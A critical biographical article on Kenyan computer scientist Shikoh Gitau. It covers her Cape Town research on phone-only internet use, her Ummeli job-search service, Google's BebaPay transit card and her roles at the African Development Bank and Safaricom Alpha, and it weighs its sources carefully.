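# Shikoh Gitau: a career from computer science at the University of Cape Town to founding Qhala

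## Studies in Nairobi and Cape Town and the first research on phone internet use, 2001 to 2010

Shikoh Gitau is a Kenyan computer scientist who designs digital services for people with little money and little schooling. She earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Cape Town, where she built Ummeli, a phone-based service for writing CVs and finding jobs. She then worked for Google, the African Development Bank and the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom. In 2020 she founded Qhala, a digital innovation company in Nairobi.

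Most of the detail on Gitau's early years comes from two documents. *Designing Ummeli* (Gitau, 2012), her doctoral thesis, includes a CV with dates for her degrees, jobs and scholarships. *Becoming Dr Shikoh Gitau*, a first-person account that CIO Africa published in May 2024, gives the story behind those dates. Where their dates differ, the CV is the safer source because she wrote it within a few years of the events.

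### From Nairobi to Cape Town

By her own account, Gitau left Kisumu Girls, a secondary school in western Kenya, with an overall C and a D in English, having worked at mathematics and neglected her other subjects. Her grade was too low for direct entry to university, so she entered Africa Nazarene University in Nairobi through its pre-university course. She studied computer science there from 2001 to 2005 and, according to her CV, finished in the top 5% of her class. The university sent her home several times over unpaid fees, until a German couple heard of her and gave her a scholarship.

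In 2005 Gitau was a finalist for a Rhodes scholarship to Oxford but did not win it, which she attributes to a reference letter from someone who hardly knew her. While looking into scholarships, she had come across the University of Cape Town, which had recently started a course combining computer science and social development, and she applied by courier. In December 2005 she began work at the Centre for Multiparty Democracy, an organisation that Kenya's political parties had founded with Dutch government support, and she rose from assistant to project coordinator. A contact of the centre with links to Cape Town took a new application to the registrar in person. The university admitted her within two weeks but did not mention funding. She left the centre in February 2007 and flew to Cape Town on a one-way ticket, which the German couple paid for. Her CV lists a departmental scholarship in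 2007 and a university scholarship for international students in 2008.

Gary Marsden, a computer scientist at Cape Town who worked on the design of phone software, took her into his already full research group and supervised both her degrees. Her second doctoral supervisor, Jonathan Donner of Microsoft Research India, studied how people in developing countries use phones and was also her boss for a time. Her CV lists her as a research assistant for Microsoft Research in Cape Town from November 2008 to June 2010, while CIO Africa gives the end date as December 2010, the month she started at Google.

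The institute of Hasso Plattner, a founder of the German software company SAP, funded Gitau's doctorate. She recalls that the institute wanted three papers a year on top of the Cape Town dissertation, and that she spent every summer and part of each winter in Berlin. Her CV dates the Plattner fellowship to 2009 and the start of the doctorate to February 2010. Her fieldwork had begun in November 2008, so much of the research in the thesis predates the doctorate.

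### Phones for voter education

Her field is information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), the design and study of digital tools for poor communities. Gitau calls it an interventionist science because its researchers bring technology into a community to improve people's livelihoods. A program that people can operate without errors may therefore still fail if it doesn't improve their lives.

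Gitau's master's thesis, *ICT Aided Citizenry Participation*, applied this approach to elections. The idea dated from her time at the Centre for Multiparty Democracy, where she had worked on a communication plan for Kenya's 2007 general election. Voter education means telling citizens how, when, where and why to vote, and it ought to reach everyone. According to figures she cited, about five in a hundred Africans had access to a computer and a similar share used the internet, but there were roughly three mobile phones for every ten people. Phones could also play sound and video for people who could not read. The obstacles were the price of messages and data and the lack of a signal in remote places.

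Her answer was the Big Board, a system that other researchers had developed and that she adapted. It works like this:

- A screen in a public place shows a set of cover images. Each one stands for a "media pack", a bundle of audio, video, pictures or text. A cheaper version replaces the screen with a printed poster.
- A passer-by photographs a cover with a camera phone and sends the photo to a nearby computer over Bluetooth, the short-range radio link built into many phones.
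- The computer matches the photo to a cover by image recognition and sends back the files.

The transfer doesn't use a phone network, so it is free, and the user can pass the files on to friends. Gitau added a media pack generator, a program for staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to assemble packs without a technician, and built three rounds of prototypes. She worked with Media Focus on Africa, a Kenyan group that had previously employed her, and the Institute for Democracy in South Africa, where she also consulted part time.

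Gitau was in Kenya for the December 2007 election and the violence that followed. She came to believe that text messages had helped fuel the killing, which complicated her case for the phone as a tool of democracy.

Gitau's findings stressed the value of pragmatism, which meant extending the technology that people already have and leaving the knowledge of voters and the measurement of impact to organisations that know how to do both. One of the NGOs was working the system into its strategy as she finished. This is evidence only about NGOs, however, because Gitau had made them her participants instead of individual voters and hoped that the benefit would reach voters through them. She also acknowledged the hardware's limits. The computer needs electricity even though the poster does not, new content means printing a new poster, and equipment left out in public at election time may not survive.

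### Khayelitsha and the training

The doctoral research addressed gaps in an earlier project, for which Donner and Gitau had interviewed 39 people around Cape Town who used the internet on their phones. They had struggled to find adult women who did so. Many women they approached did not know that a phone could go online, or found it too complicated. Others left it to brothers, husbands and sons. The interviews also covered only people who had already succeeded in getting online. To see first attempts, the team decided to teach a group of women and watch what happened.

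They used Ethnographic Action Research, a method that grew out of a UNESCO-funded assessment of community media centres. Donner, Gitau and Marsden (2011), in *Exploring Mobile-only Internet Use*, trace it to ethnography and action research. The researcher immerses herself in a community, listens patiently and takes field notes, as in ethnography, but she also aims to change something, as in action research, on terms she and the participants settle together. The work runs in a cycle of planning, doing, observing and reflecting, so that problems in one round change the next. The drawback is that the researcher becomes part of what she is measuring.

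From November 2008 to April 2009, Gitau explored Khayelitsha, a township about 35 kilometres from the centre of Cape Town where the apartheid government forcibly settled black workers in the 1980s. She put unemployment there at about 60% and cited an estimate that 90% of households lived below the poverty line. In the cybercafés she visited, nine in ten customers needed help to use a computer, but most people she asked had at least two mobile phones in their household.

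Gitau was based at Learn to Earn, a charity founded in 1989 that teaches sewing, carpentry and computing to unemployed people. The journal article omits the charity's name for confidentiality, but the thesis includes it. She spent months there with the seamstresses, learning some isiXhosa and doing a little sewing, before she began teaching.

Ten women volunteered for the training and eight stayed. Of those eight, five were in their twenties, two in their thirties and one in her fifties. Three had finished high school. The median household income was 3,000 rand a month, about $400 at the time, which is slightly above the South African poverty line. None had ever used a computer, but all of them already owned a phone that could connect to the internet, though most did not know it.

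After the first class, a 45-minute session for the whole group, half the women wanted to drop out because they felt less capable than their friends. Gitau switched to individual lessons, then began teaching each woman something different so that they would have to teach one another, which they did in their own language. The lessons continued over 13 weeks of frequent half-day visits, spent mostly on sewing and ordinary talk. The project gave each woman 30 rand of airtime, about $4, to pay for going online.

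### Six obstacles after access

*After Access* (Gitau, Marsden and Donner, 2010), a four-page note for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, describes the technical side of what the researchers saw. The women's handsets could connect to the internet, data cost about 12 US cents a megabyte, and they could prepay without a contract, yet none of them was online. The paper names six obstacles, three involving the handset and the phone operator and three involving the services reached through them.

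The first obstacle was connecting to the internet. A phone of this generation needed the operator's settings for GPRS, the mobile data service of the time, before it could load a page. Users could request the settings through a menu on the phone, but the menus of all three main South African operators were unclear and asked for the handset's make and model number. Several times, users received an error message saying that the operator did not support the phone. Calling or visiting a service centre was more reliable, though staff also needed the model details.

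Users also had to accept terms and conditions before they could leave the operator's home page, which could puzzle someone who had never seen a user agreement. One operator placed its own branding above and below websites that people reached through its premium service. On the phone's small screen, the banner could fill the view, and some of the women did not realise that the site they wanted was further down.

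Menus were the third problem, because every phone seemed to put the internet in a different place. One woman's Samsung kept the browser in a folder called "Fun", along with the games. Another had a globe marked "WWW", and others had an item called "Internet". Some Samsungs had an unlabelled internet key in the middle of the navigation pad, which the women found by pressing it accidentally. On one Nokia the browser was under "Services", and on another it was under "WAP". These differences mattered more than usual because the women were teaching one another, and directions for one handset could be useless on the next.

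The fourth obstacle was the password. All the women knew PINs from bank machines and SIM cards. When a website required a password, many typed their PIN, which the site might well reject because sites have different rules for password length and characters.

Fifth, many websites had no version for phone browsers, and all the mobile sites the women found were in English. Opera Mini, a free browser that shrinks full-size pages to fit a phone and lets the user zoom in, was a decent workaround and grew more popular over the weeks.

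The last obstacle was email. Most other online services required an email address, but most email providers would not let anyone create one from a phone. Gmail's mobile page told users to visit the site "on your computer". The team got round this by loading the full site in Opera Mini, but one woman then had to copy out distorted characters from a picture to prove she was human. Her phone could not display the picture, and the advice on the screen was to log in from a desktop. Facebook accepted a phone number instead of an email address, which helped make it the group's favourite social network.

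Most of these problems are nuisances for someone with a computer. Gitau and colleagues attribute the difference between computer owners and phone-only users to redundancy. A computer owner whose phone settings fail can use the internet at home, work or school and fix the phone later. Someone who can only get online by phone has no alternative, so a single failure at any step can keep her offline for good. Computer owners also already know what a password or a browser is, and the designers had relied on that knowledge without noticing. Gitau and colleagues do not accuse anyone of excluding phone users on purpose.

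They proposed modest remedies. Operators could issue an email address with every SIM card, or websites could accept the SIM number as proof of identity. Nokia and Microsoft had just begun to offer email accounts that people could open from a phone. (Microsoft Research India, Donner's employer, had helped to pay for the study.) The researchers also imagined a service that would ask a job-seeker a series of questions and assemble the answers into a CV.

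### Six months later

In October 2009 the team followed up with seven of the eight women. All seven could still open a browser and run a search. Six had gone online since the training, using airtime they had bought themselves, and five could write an email without help. Donner and colleagues nevertheless count only two of the seven as established users. They place four between use and non-use, and one had stopped.

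The six technical obstacles explain only part of this. One woman lost three handsets in separate muggings and could not find the browser on the replacements. Another lost the phone she had bought for looking up jobs. A third had used hers as security for a loan to fetch her child from the Eastern Cape, and by the time she got it back she had forgotten her email password. Several lacked airtime or free evenings. The woman who had stopped said she was too busy. She had earlier given up the chat service MXit because her husband was jealous of the people she might meet there.

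Most of them had joined the training to find work, and none had found a job through the internet. One had two interviews and an offer, but could not take the job because her identity card had been stolen. Another got replies from employers but had no way to make the electronic CV they asked for. One woman found a care course by search, arranged her place by email for less than 3 rand, and had finished the course by the time of the follow-up. Four were teaching other people, and five wanted to learn to use a computer. The authors concede that the project was hard to call a success in terms of jobs, but argue that the women gained confidence. They may be right, but the women reported this to the team that had trained them, which may have influenced their answers.

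The study appears in several publications, all based on the same eight women. An early conference paper covered the training, and *A second look at the mobile-only internet* (Gitau, Donner and Marsden, 2010), presented at a workshop in Delhi, covered the follow-up. The 2011 journal article included both, and a chapter of the thesis describes the study again. *After Access* also draws on it.

Eight volunteers from one charity are enough to show that the obstacles existed, since a sign-up page that sends phone users to a desktop does so for everyone. They are too few to show how common each obstacle was or which kept the most people offline, and without an untrained group for comparison, the study cannot show what the training achieved. The claim that the obstacles might have been insurmountable without help is therefore a guess, and a survey cited in the paper's literature review counts against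 a strong version of it. In that survey, 68% of 11th-grade students at low-income Cape Town schools had used the internet on a phone the day before. Teenagers were evidently getting past the settings and menus, and the researchers' earlier interviews suggest that friends and relatives set up the phones, often so that they could all chat on MXit for a fraction of the price of a text message. The barrier was probably highest for adults who had no friends or relatives able to help.

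## Ummeli and the doctoral thesis, 2010 to 2013

For her doctorate, Gitau built the CV service she and her colleagues had imagined. She called it Ummeli, which means "mediator" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. Gitau traces the idea to one of the eight women she had taught, who came running with her phone to show Gitau an emailed reply from the care course she had applied to the day before.

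### What it cost to look for work

At Learn to Earn, Gitau interviewed students, graduates and visitors about how they looked for work. They asked friends and relatives who had jobs, went door to door, read newspaper listings or, if they knew how, searched the internet. Many said cost was their biggest problem. The cybercafé at the Khayelitsha mall had 16 computers, and whenever Gitau visited, customers were making CVs on eight to ten of them. A staff member estimated that the shop produced about 1,500 pages of CVs a week.

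Gitau estimated a job-seeker's monthly costs from the interviews and from prices at one cybercafé, two shops in shipping containers and the charity. She assumed a return trip to central Cape Town five days a week.

| Item | Price each (rand) | Per month (rand) |
|---|---|---|
| Train, one way | 5 | 200 |
| Taxi, one way | 10 | 400 |
| Newspaper | 5 | 100 |
| Computer with internet, one hour | 5 | 100 |
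| Preparing a CV | 10 | 10 |
| Printing, one page | 0.50 | 12 |

A fax cost another 5 rand, which the monthly column leaves out. The thesis gives the total as 816 rand, but the items add up to 822. More importantly, the total includes both train and taxi fares. Someone who only took the train would have spent 422 rand, and someone who only took taxis 622. Friends also shared costs, for instance by pooling money for a weekly train ticket that they all used. Even so, 422 rand is a seventh of the median monthly household income among the eight women.

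### From paper form to phone

Learn to Earn already had a manual system for placing people in jobs. Candidates filled in a paper form, and a placement officer checked the answers with them in their own language and entered the result in a database. The officer then looked for suitable jobs in newspapers, on websites and among employers the charity knew. Gitau and the charity's staff moved this system to the phone, and a developer she hired, Milton Madanda, wrote the software.

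The first version, MobileCV, came out in April 2010 as a program that users downloaded. It worked like this:

1. The user registered and answered questions on a series of 13 screens. Dates and levels of education came from fixed lists, because the charity had warned that open questions would produce poor CVs.
2. The phone sent the answers to a server, which laid them out as a PDF and stored it at a permanent web address.
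3. The user entered an employer's email address or fax number, and the server sent the CV.

By November 2010 Ummeli had three parts. Job-seekers used MobileCV, which now also listed jobs and training courses. The mediator was a website where the placement officer could correct CVs with the user's permission, filter them by skill, education, age, gender or location, and match people to vacancies. The third part was a program that searched job sites and classified adverts for eight kinds of work the charity's students wanted most, and the officer could add other vacancies by hand.

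The partnership platform let charities publish their training courses on Ummeli without building their own websites. Gitau added it after finding almost nothing online about courses for people with little schooling. Of ten organisations she contacted, only two had websites, one of them Learn to Earn. Both sites were out of date and aimed at donors, and neither had a version for phones.

### What the users changed

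Testing began with the eight women and a computing class of 22, then spread through the student body to about 200 people. Gitau also approached six companies that hired people with few formal skills. Two of them, an agency for domestic workers and a cleaning contractor, agreed to try the system. They asked for a more attractive CV and a short note in the email naming the applicant and the job.

One job-seeker asked how he could use Ummeli to tell his whole community, not just a friend, about a vacancy at a greengrocer's. Gitau therefore let users post jobs, which appeared among the listings from the web. She had also limited how many categories of work each person could see, to keep the screen uncluttered, but she removed the limit because people were looking on behalf of husbands and friends too.

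People also often asked for somewhere to keep copies of their identity cards, driving licences and certificates. Gitau added a feature for uploading photographs of them, though it was the hardest part to build and the phones' cameras took poor pictures. People whose handsets did not support it borrowed a friend's and swapped SIM cards or login details.

Gitau made other changes to suit the way people lived. Users filled in their CVs between classes or while doing something else at home, and early versions often crashed when they left the program, losing everything they had typed. She put a save button on every screen. She also added a field for a second contact, because someone whose phone was stolen or pawned could miss a job offer.

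She had less success with passwords. Of 65 people in one part of the study, 50 let at least one other person use their profile to look for work. This was a security risk because the profiles could contain identity documents, and Gitau describes the problem as unresolved.

### What it cost to use Ummeli

Gitau's estimate starts from a data price of 2 rand for 10 megabytes, or 20 cents a megabyte. The summary table in the thesis then adds up the tasks:

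- downloading the program, 20 cents
- registering and writing a CV, 10 cents
- uploading documents, 10 cents
- posting a job, browsing and sending a CV by email or fax, 10 cents altogether
- sending a text message, 80 cents.

That makes 1.30 rand, but two of the entries are too low by her own figures. The program was 2 megabytes, so downloading it cost 40 cents, the figure she gives in the text of the thesis. Uploading five documents of 300 kilobytes each would cost about 30 cents. With both corrections the total is 1.70 rand, nearly half of it for the text message.

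In practice, new users reported spending about 5 rand and returning users about 2. Gitau attributes the difference to technical trouble, such as downloads that failed and had to start again. Another reason may be that the assumed price of data was too low. Her earlier paper on the eight women put the price at about 12 US cents a megabyte, nearly five times as much. At that price, the download alone would have cost almost 2 rand.

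Gitau concludes that Ummeli was much cheaper than the usual ways of looking for work. That is probably right, but the figures of 5 rand and 816 rand are not comparable, because the first covers a single use and the second covers a month and consists mostly of fares. Ummeli could save someone the trip to hand in a CV, but they would still have to travel to interviews.

A fairer comparison is the cost of one application. At the shops, the first application cost 20 rand for an hour online, a typed CV and a fax, and later ones cost 10 rand because the CV already existed. With Ummeli, the first cost 5 rand and later ones cost 2 rand. Part of that saving was a subsidy, since users paid only for data and the service paid for the fax.

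### The Human Access Point and Mediated Design

Gitau worked in the tradition of participatory design, which treats a system's future users as experts who should help design it. She saw a difficulty with people who had never used the internet, because they could not picture what an online service might do for them. Marsden and colleagues had proposed addressing this with a Human Access Point, a member of the community who understands what technology can do and stands in for the others during the design work. Learn to Earn took this role. Its placement manager, whom the thesis calls Babs, represented the job-seekers, and Susan, an employer, represented employers.

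Both were happy with MobileCV. But when it reached the job-seekers, they had almost nothing to suggest except that the colours should be more like those of the chat service MXit. None of them had seen a prototype before, and they assumed the program was finished. Focus groups produced no ideas either. In desperation, Gitau told people to form whatever groups they liked and present their "desires" for Ummeli. The word came from Babs, who used the isiXhosa *umnqweno* to ask people what they could have instead of what they lacked. The groups sat in circles without a fixed leader and talked over one another. In two hours Gitau got what two months of sessions had failed to produce, including the question about the greengrocer's.

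She concluded that relying on a stand-in had hidden some of the users' needs. Someone who deals with job-seekers every day may stop noticing certain problems, and will have her own ideas about how the system should work. Mediated Design keeps the intermediary but adds the users. In the first cycle of a project, the designers work with the intermediary to identify a need and build something people can try. In later cycles the users take part directly, and the intermediary helps each side to understand the other, including customs and figures of speech that an outsider would miss. The thesis proposes several techniques for this:

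- **Deep hanging out** means spending whole days with people and learning from ordinary conversation. Gitau took the phrase from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, and turned to it after formal interviews had failed.
- **Narrative probes** are stories that get people talking about a technology they don't yet know. Babs told one about a beggar in Kimberley, a diamond-mining town, who sat under the same tree all his life. When he died, the people digging his grave there found a box of diamonds. Her point was that a program nobody opens is no use to anyone.
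- **Oratory units** replace focus groups. They have no leader, and the discussion starts from a story or a riddle.
- **Role play**, with plenty of joking, lets users act out how they would use the system.

Gitau thinks ordinary user-centred design is sometimes enough. She recommends Mediated Design when designers and users have such different values and expectations that they misread each other, which she calls a rationality clash. The project also needs to be long enough for several rounds of work.

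The evidence for it comes from one project. By the session that finally worked, the question, the format and the facilitator's role had all changed at once, and the users had had time to get used to the program, so it's hard to know which of these mattered. Gitau considered using a control group of untrained people, to see whether they would offer more ideas, but dropped the plan because users would not agree to withhold help from their neighbours, and she realised that they would teach one another anyway. She admits to improvising much of the work, "mostly muddling along until 'by chance', something worked".

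### Did people find work?

About six months after the launch, Gitau hired a journalist who had never heard of Ummeli to report on it. He contacted 24 users, all with ties to Learn to Earn, and found them highly satisfied. Babs told him that people had entered more than 60 CVs in Ummeli in two months, far more than the charity had in the database it had used since 2005. He also heard of people who had got jobs through Ummeli. He was from outside the university, but the project paid for his report and the users he contacted came from the charity that had helped to design the service.

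In 2012 a second evaluation reached users beyond the charity. In 173 usable answers to an open question, 31 people (18%) said they had found jobs, 135 said they had not and seven said they had been invited to interviews. The thesis gives the share invited to interviews as 0.57%, but seven out of 173 is 4%.

These people chose to respond, so they may not be typical of the tens of thousands who had signed up by then. There is also no way to know how many of the 31 would have found work without Ummeli. Some users complained of scam adverts, a serious problem on a service for people with little money.

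Gitau judges Ummeli a success. She aimed to reduce the cost of looking for work, and her evidence supports the claim that Ummeli did so, though the size of the saving is uncertain. She also assesses the project against several checklists for development work. Her methods meet four of the five principles on one checklist, and the fifth calls for a project lasting 10 to 20 years. But the checklists mostly cover how a project involves people and whether it can last. In one entry she credits Ummeli with needing no training, although the first users had needed repeated sessions in isiXhosa.

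The evidence that Ummeli got people into work is much weaker, since nearly four in five respondents in 2012 had not found a job. Gitau acknowledged that a better way to find vacancies cannot make up for a shortage of them. She suggested looking into small paid tasks that people could do on their phones.

### Growth under the Praekelt Foundation

Gitau had arranged enough support to keep Ummeli running for two years and was looking for a longer-term home for it when she met Gustav Praekelt, whose foundation builds phone services for people living in poverty. The Praekelt Foundation took over Ummeli and, in September 2011, relaunched it as part of Young Africa Live, a youth portal with more than a million users. The new version was a mobile website, so users didn't have to download anything, and the phone operator Vodacom carried it free on the front page of its mobile site.

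A chart on the thesis cover shows Ummeli growing from 30 users in April 2010 to 2,000 that December and 5,000 in June 2011. It had 30,000 by December 2011 and 75,000 by June 2012. Most of the growth therefore came after the relaunch, and a place on the front page of a large operator's site probably explains much of it. The relaunched version also began with only the core features, such as the CV builder, so its popularity is weak evidence for Mediated Design.

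The thesis gives several user totals for Ummeli in the middle of 2012: "over 80,000" in the abstract, 85,000 in the introduction and just over 81,000 in the chapter on impact, with about 1,500 people joining each week. The acknowledgements round the total up to 100,000. About 80,000 is a reasonable figure, but it isn't a count of people looking for work. The cover carries a message from a professional hunter who had sent his CV to two game lodges and become head ranger at one of them. He had first taken Ummeli for a youth chatroom, and he pleaded with other users to stop treating it as one.

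The service was still running in June 2013, according to UCT News' *How Gitau got to Google* (2013), and the university hoped it would soon reach other African countries. Later biographies of Gitau describe Ummeli as her invention but don't mention what became of it.

### The scholarships and M-Ganga

The thesis is dated October 2012, and Gitau graduated in June 2013, when she had been at Google for more than two years. Marsden told UCT News that her study had caught Google's attention and that the company had given her a prestigious scholarship. He added that the Speaker of South Africa's Parliament had sent her a letter of congratulation, even though she was not South African.

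Her CV lists a Grace Hopper scholarship in 2009 and Google's Anita Borg scholarship in 2010, which later accounts have merged. According to Aspen Global Innovators' *Shikoh Gitau*, a biography from after she founded Qhala, she received the Anita Borg scholarship at the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, for "her inventions and thesis". She did not finish the thesis until two years later, so it cannot have won her the scholarship, but the research for it may well have helped, as Marsden's account suggests.

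Aspen Global Innovators also describe her as the first African to win the Anita Borg scholarship. IT History Society's *Shikoh Gitau* does too, but it lists its author as unknown, and its wording is so similar that it hardly counts as a second source. Neither biography gives evidence for the claim, which may be true but remains unconfirmed. The university's article praises her highly and mentions the scholarship, but doesn't call her the first African to receive it.

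The same two biographies credit her with a health app called M-Ganga, but they give no date, partner or number of users, and it does not appear in the CV she included with her thesis. Without a paper, a project record or an account from someone who used the app, there is no good basis for listing it alongside Ummeli as an established achievement.

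## Google, the African Development Bank and Safaricom, 2010 to 2020

Gitau joined Google in December 2010 as a user experience researcher. She told UCT News that she was the company's first in Africa (*Q&A with Shikoh Gitau*, 2013), and she later covered emerging markets in general. She talked to users and passed on what she learned to teams planning new products or improving old ones. Her CV also lists working out what "usability" meant in Africa, and outreach to academics, software developers and women in computing. She had a full draft of her thesis when she joined, but rewriting it took another two years.

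### The paper behind the job offer

In her 2024 account for CIO Africa, Gitau traces the job to a conference paper about rape in South Africa. She proposed using network triangulation, which estimates a phone's location from nearby masts. A woman who had signed up would get an automatic text message when she walked near a place where rapes had been reported. Gitau recalls winning a scholarship to present the paper in Atlanta, where Megan Smith, then a Google vice-president, was in the audience. Smith mentioned the paper in a keynote speech the next day, and the job offer followed.

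The publication list in Gitau's thesis, which runs to December 2010, has no such paper. Its only Atlanta entry is *After Access*, an April 2010 paper on phone-only internet users. But much of the story fits the 2009 Grace Hopper Celebration. Gitau had a scholarship from that conference and presented a paper there on the Khayelitsha women's first use of the internet. Smith was a keynote speaker and, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, talked about using text alerts to tell women in parts of Africa which routes were safe.

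*A Report from the Grace Hopper Celebration of Women in Computing* (Libeskind-Hadas, 2009) confirms that the conference took place in Tucson, Arizona. The next one was due to be held in Atlanta (LatisLaw, *High on Tech*), which may be how the two cities got mixed up. Gitau may have described the warning service in Tucson without publishing a paper on it. But the magazine's summary of the speech doesn't name her, so it cannot confirm that Smith got the example from her.

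A newspaper profile from around the time she joined Google gives a different emphasis. Waweru, in *Genius who captured Google's heart*, does not mention the rape warnings and says that Gitau won the company's Anita Borg scholarship with a proposal called M-Ganga. The system would store traditional healers' knowledge so that it did not die with them. This is better evidence for M-Ganga than the later biographies offer, but it is evidence of a proposal, not of an app that people used. (Gitau was also not the only African winner in 2010. List (2010), who announced the scholarships for Google, named Sinini Ncube of Rhodes University as well.)

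### BebaPay

Gitau says she built BebaPay "from scratch" at Google, where people rejected the idea until her team collected data to justify it. BebaPay was a prepaid card for bus fares in Nairobi, including fares on matatus, the privately owned minibuses that carry about a third of the city's residents to and from work. Google began a pilot with Kenya's Equity Bank in early 2012, and the two launched the card in April 2013.

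Okonkwo (2013), the product manager who announced the launch for Google, and BBC News' *The technology modernising Kenya's matatus* explain how it worked:

1. The passenger picked up a card at a main bus stop. This required a Google account but not a bank account.
2. The passenger loaded money onto the card at an Equity Bank branch or by phone.
3. On the bus, the passenger tapped the card against the conductor's Android phone, which ran a free Google app. The two communicated by near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over a few centimetres, and the fare moved from the card to the phone. This worked without an internet connection.
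4. The passenger received a free text message confirming the payment and could check past spending on a website.

An executive in Nairobi told The New York Times that Google supplied the technology free and wanted new users in return (*Transit Cards to Replace Cash on Kenyan Minibuses Are a Hard Sell*, 2014). Analysts quoted in Weiss's *Google Unveils Electronic-Payment Cards for Buses in Kenya* (2013) thought the company mainly wanted information about what people bought and where they travelled. Google also planned to extend the card to shops and small traders, who could take payments on a phone instead of buying a till.

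According to the New York Times, the idea came from some Google executives in Nairobi who looked out at the matatus on a rainy day, when fares double, and wondered about a transit card. The Kenyan team then designed it with engineers from Google's laboratory in Zurich. Neither this article nor the other press reports on BebaPay mention Gitau. She could still have played an important role, since user researchers rarely appear in such stories, and gathering data to persuade sceptical colleagues is the kind of work Google had hired her to do. But "from scratch" is too strong, because the product involved a bank and engineers in two countries.

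### Why BebaPay ended

Matatu passengers paid in cash, which owners could not track. Owners therefore charged crews a flat daily fee, and the driver and conductor split the rest of the takings, which rewarded them for speeding and overloading. Card payments would record every fare, so owners could check the takings and the government could tax them. Supporters hoped that crews would move to monthly wages, drive more carefully and find it harder to bribe the police.

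The card depended on conductors, who had much to lose from it. The government ordered all matatus to stop taking cash by 1 July 2014, but most conductors still refused cards, and the government postponed the deadline by several months. Some owners were also reluctant.

Aruho, Behrens and colleagues (2021), in *A case study of matatu cashless fare collection initiatives in Nairobi*, interviewed 15 people involved in such schemes and surveyed six matatu crew members. They found that the organisers had not consulted the industry beforehand, crews had sabotaged the equipment, and cartels had undercut the fares of operators who complied. There was also no clearing house to settle payments between different banks' cards. The study is small and covers cashless schemes in general, so it cannot show which of these problems hurt BebaPay most.

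In February 2015 Google announced that BebaPay would stop working on 15 March. A spokeswoman said the company was "consolidating projects to focus on less within the payments space". PYMNTS's *Google Bags Kenyan Payments Scheme* gives some support for this, because Google had ended a similar card at a university in Manila the previous November. But according to Nation's *Recall of 'BebaPay' card leaves 700,000 commuters stranded* (2015), BebaPay also faced competition from other banks and from Safaricom, Gitau's later employer, and Equity Bank had begun marketing a prepaid MasterCard weeks before the announcement.

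The figure of 700,000 came from sources at the bank and counts people who had signed up. PYMNTS put the number using BebaPay at just over 100,000, or about one in seven of those who had signed up. After the closure, users could still spend their balances, move them to the new Equity card or have them refunded. Nairobi News' *Google withdraws support for BebaPay PSV payments card* (2015) also reported that refunds could go to a mobile money account.

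Gitau left Google in November 2013, more than a year before BebaPay ended. She now cites it as a lesson in how innovation works, because a company that lets people experiment will have to drop some of the results.

### iHub Research and the Change Agent award

While at Google, Gitau also helped to start iHub Research, the research department of iHub, a shared workspace for Nairobi's technology community. The founders of Ushahidi, a Kenyan software organisation, had set up iHub. Gitau's CV lists her as co-founder and research mentor of iHub Research from January 2011. STS Infrastructures, a site that documents the department's work, dates its official launch to iHub's first anniversary in 2011. The department studied how people in the region adopted technology, and it wrote for businesses, government and start-ups as well as academics.

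Mutuku and Okune also describe themselves as founding members. iHub hired them in 2010 to establish the department, and both worked there until 2015. According to Gitau's CV, the staff grew from two to more than 12, and she advised on strategy and projects, helped to raise money and found trainers and speakers. The two accounts are compatible because Mutuku and Okune were employees, whereas Gitau was a mentor with a job elsewhere. Her title of co-founder is therefore plausible, but it rests on her own CV.

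In June 2011 she founded a small education charity, the Guietings Education Trust, apparently named after Rainer and Dorothea Güting, to whom she dedicated her thesis. By her account, it was supporting five students and had opened a computing centre in Kamwaura, Nakuru, where 270 children and 26 adults had learned basic computer skills.

Gitau's biographies also list the Change Agent ABIE Award. According to the organisers' page, *Change Agent Abie Award*, it honours a woman from outside the United States who has created or expanded opportunities for girls and women in technology. A copy of her Wikipedia article dates her award to 31 July 2013. The year is probably right, since the CV in her 2012 thesis doesn't list the award, but the copy is weak evidence for the exact day.

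### The African Development Bank

After Google, Gitau spent a short time in India, had an offer from IBM Research and worked briefly for an NGO. She disliked the NGO work because she did not want to make people dependent on aid. In January 2015 she joined the African Development Bank, which lends to governments and companies across Africa, at its headquarters in Abidjan, Ivory Coast. That year she was also a New Voices Fellow of the Aspen Institute, an American organisation whose fellowship trains development experts to write and speak in public.

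Aspen Global Innovators say that Gitau contributed to and managed a bank programme called Technology Innovations for Inclusive Growth until August 2017. Other biographies say she advised governments on using digital technology to deliver public services. She recalls that projects at the bank took "forever" but reached millions of people once finished. She doesn't name the projects, so there is no way to check the number.

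The only product her biographies name is the Digital Government Blueprint. In its biography of her, the Africa Soft Power Project describes it as a strategic document to guide governments through digital transformation, "now adopted by Smart Africa", an alliance of African governments that promotes digital technology. The words "{put links}" follow the title, apparently an unfilled placeholder for a link. OpenForum Europe published the same biography. Tech Policy Press published a reworded version in which her advice led to the blueprint, without specifying who wrote it.

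The three biographies share an origin, so they count as one source. They do not date the blueprint, give any of its recommendations, or name a government that followed it. Establishing its contents or her share in it would require the document itself or a notice from the bank or Smart Africa. Even a confirmed adoption would be little evidence of results, since an alliance can endorse a guide without any of its members changing how they run their services.

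### Safaricom Alpha

Safaricom is Kenya's largest mobile operator and runs M-Pesa, a service for sending and receiving money by phone. In March 2017 it appointed Kamal Bhattacharya as chief innovation officer to lead Alpha, a new innovation unit. According to Maina's *What Next After Alpha?* (2018), Bhattacharya had spent 17 years at IBM before becoming head of iHub. Gitau joined in September. Business Chief's *Safaricom launches innovation centre in Nairobi* confirms her post as head of products innovation but misspells her name.

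The unit opened in October 2017, in premises that were still under construction. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Safaricom launches innovation centre to develop more off the back of M-Pesa* (2017) reported that Safaricom wanted it to study spending patterns on M-Pesa and turn the findings into new products. Later the company planned to link Alpha to a fund for investing in other businesses. Bhattacharya argued that Facebook and its rivals had connected people socially but had made little progress with payments. Safaricom already connected people, merchants and governments through payments on M-Pesa.

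Alpha's first product, Bonga, followed this reasoning by linking a social messaging app to M-Pesa. It was still a pilot in September 2018, when Bhattacharya left to work on an education start-up. TechMoran's *Safaricom head of alpha innovation resigns less than a year after joining* noted that Alpha had not announced any other product. Gitau calls the unit's work "groundbreaking" but does not name a product, and there are no published user or revenue figures to support the description.

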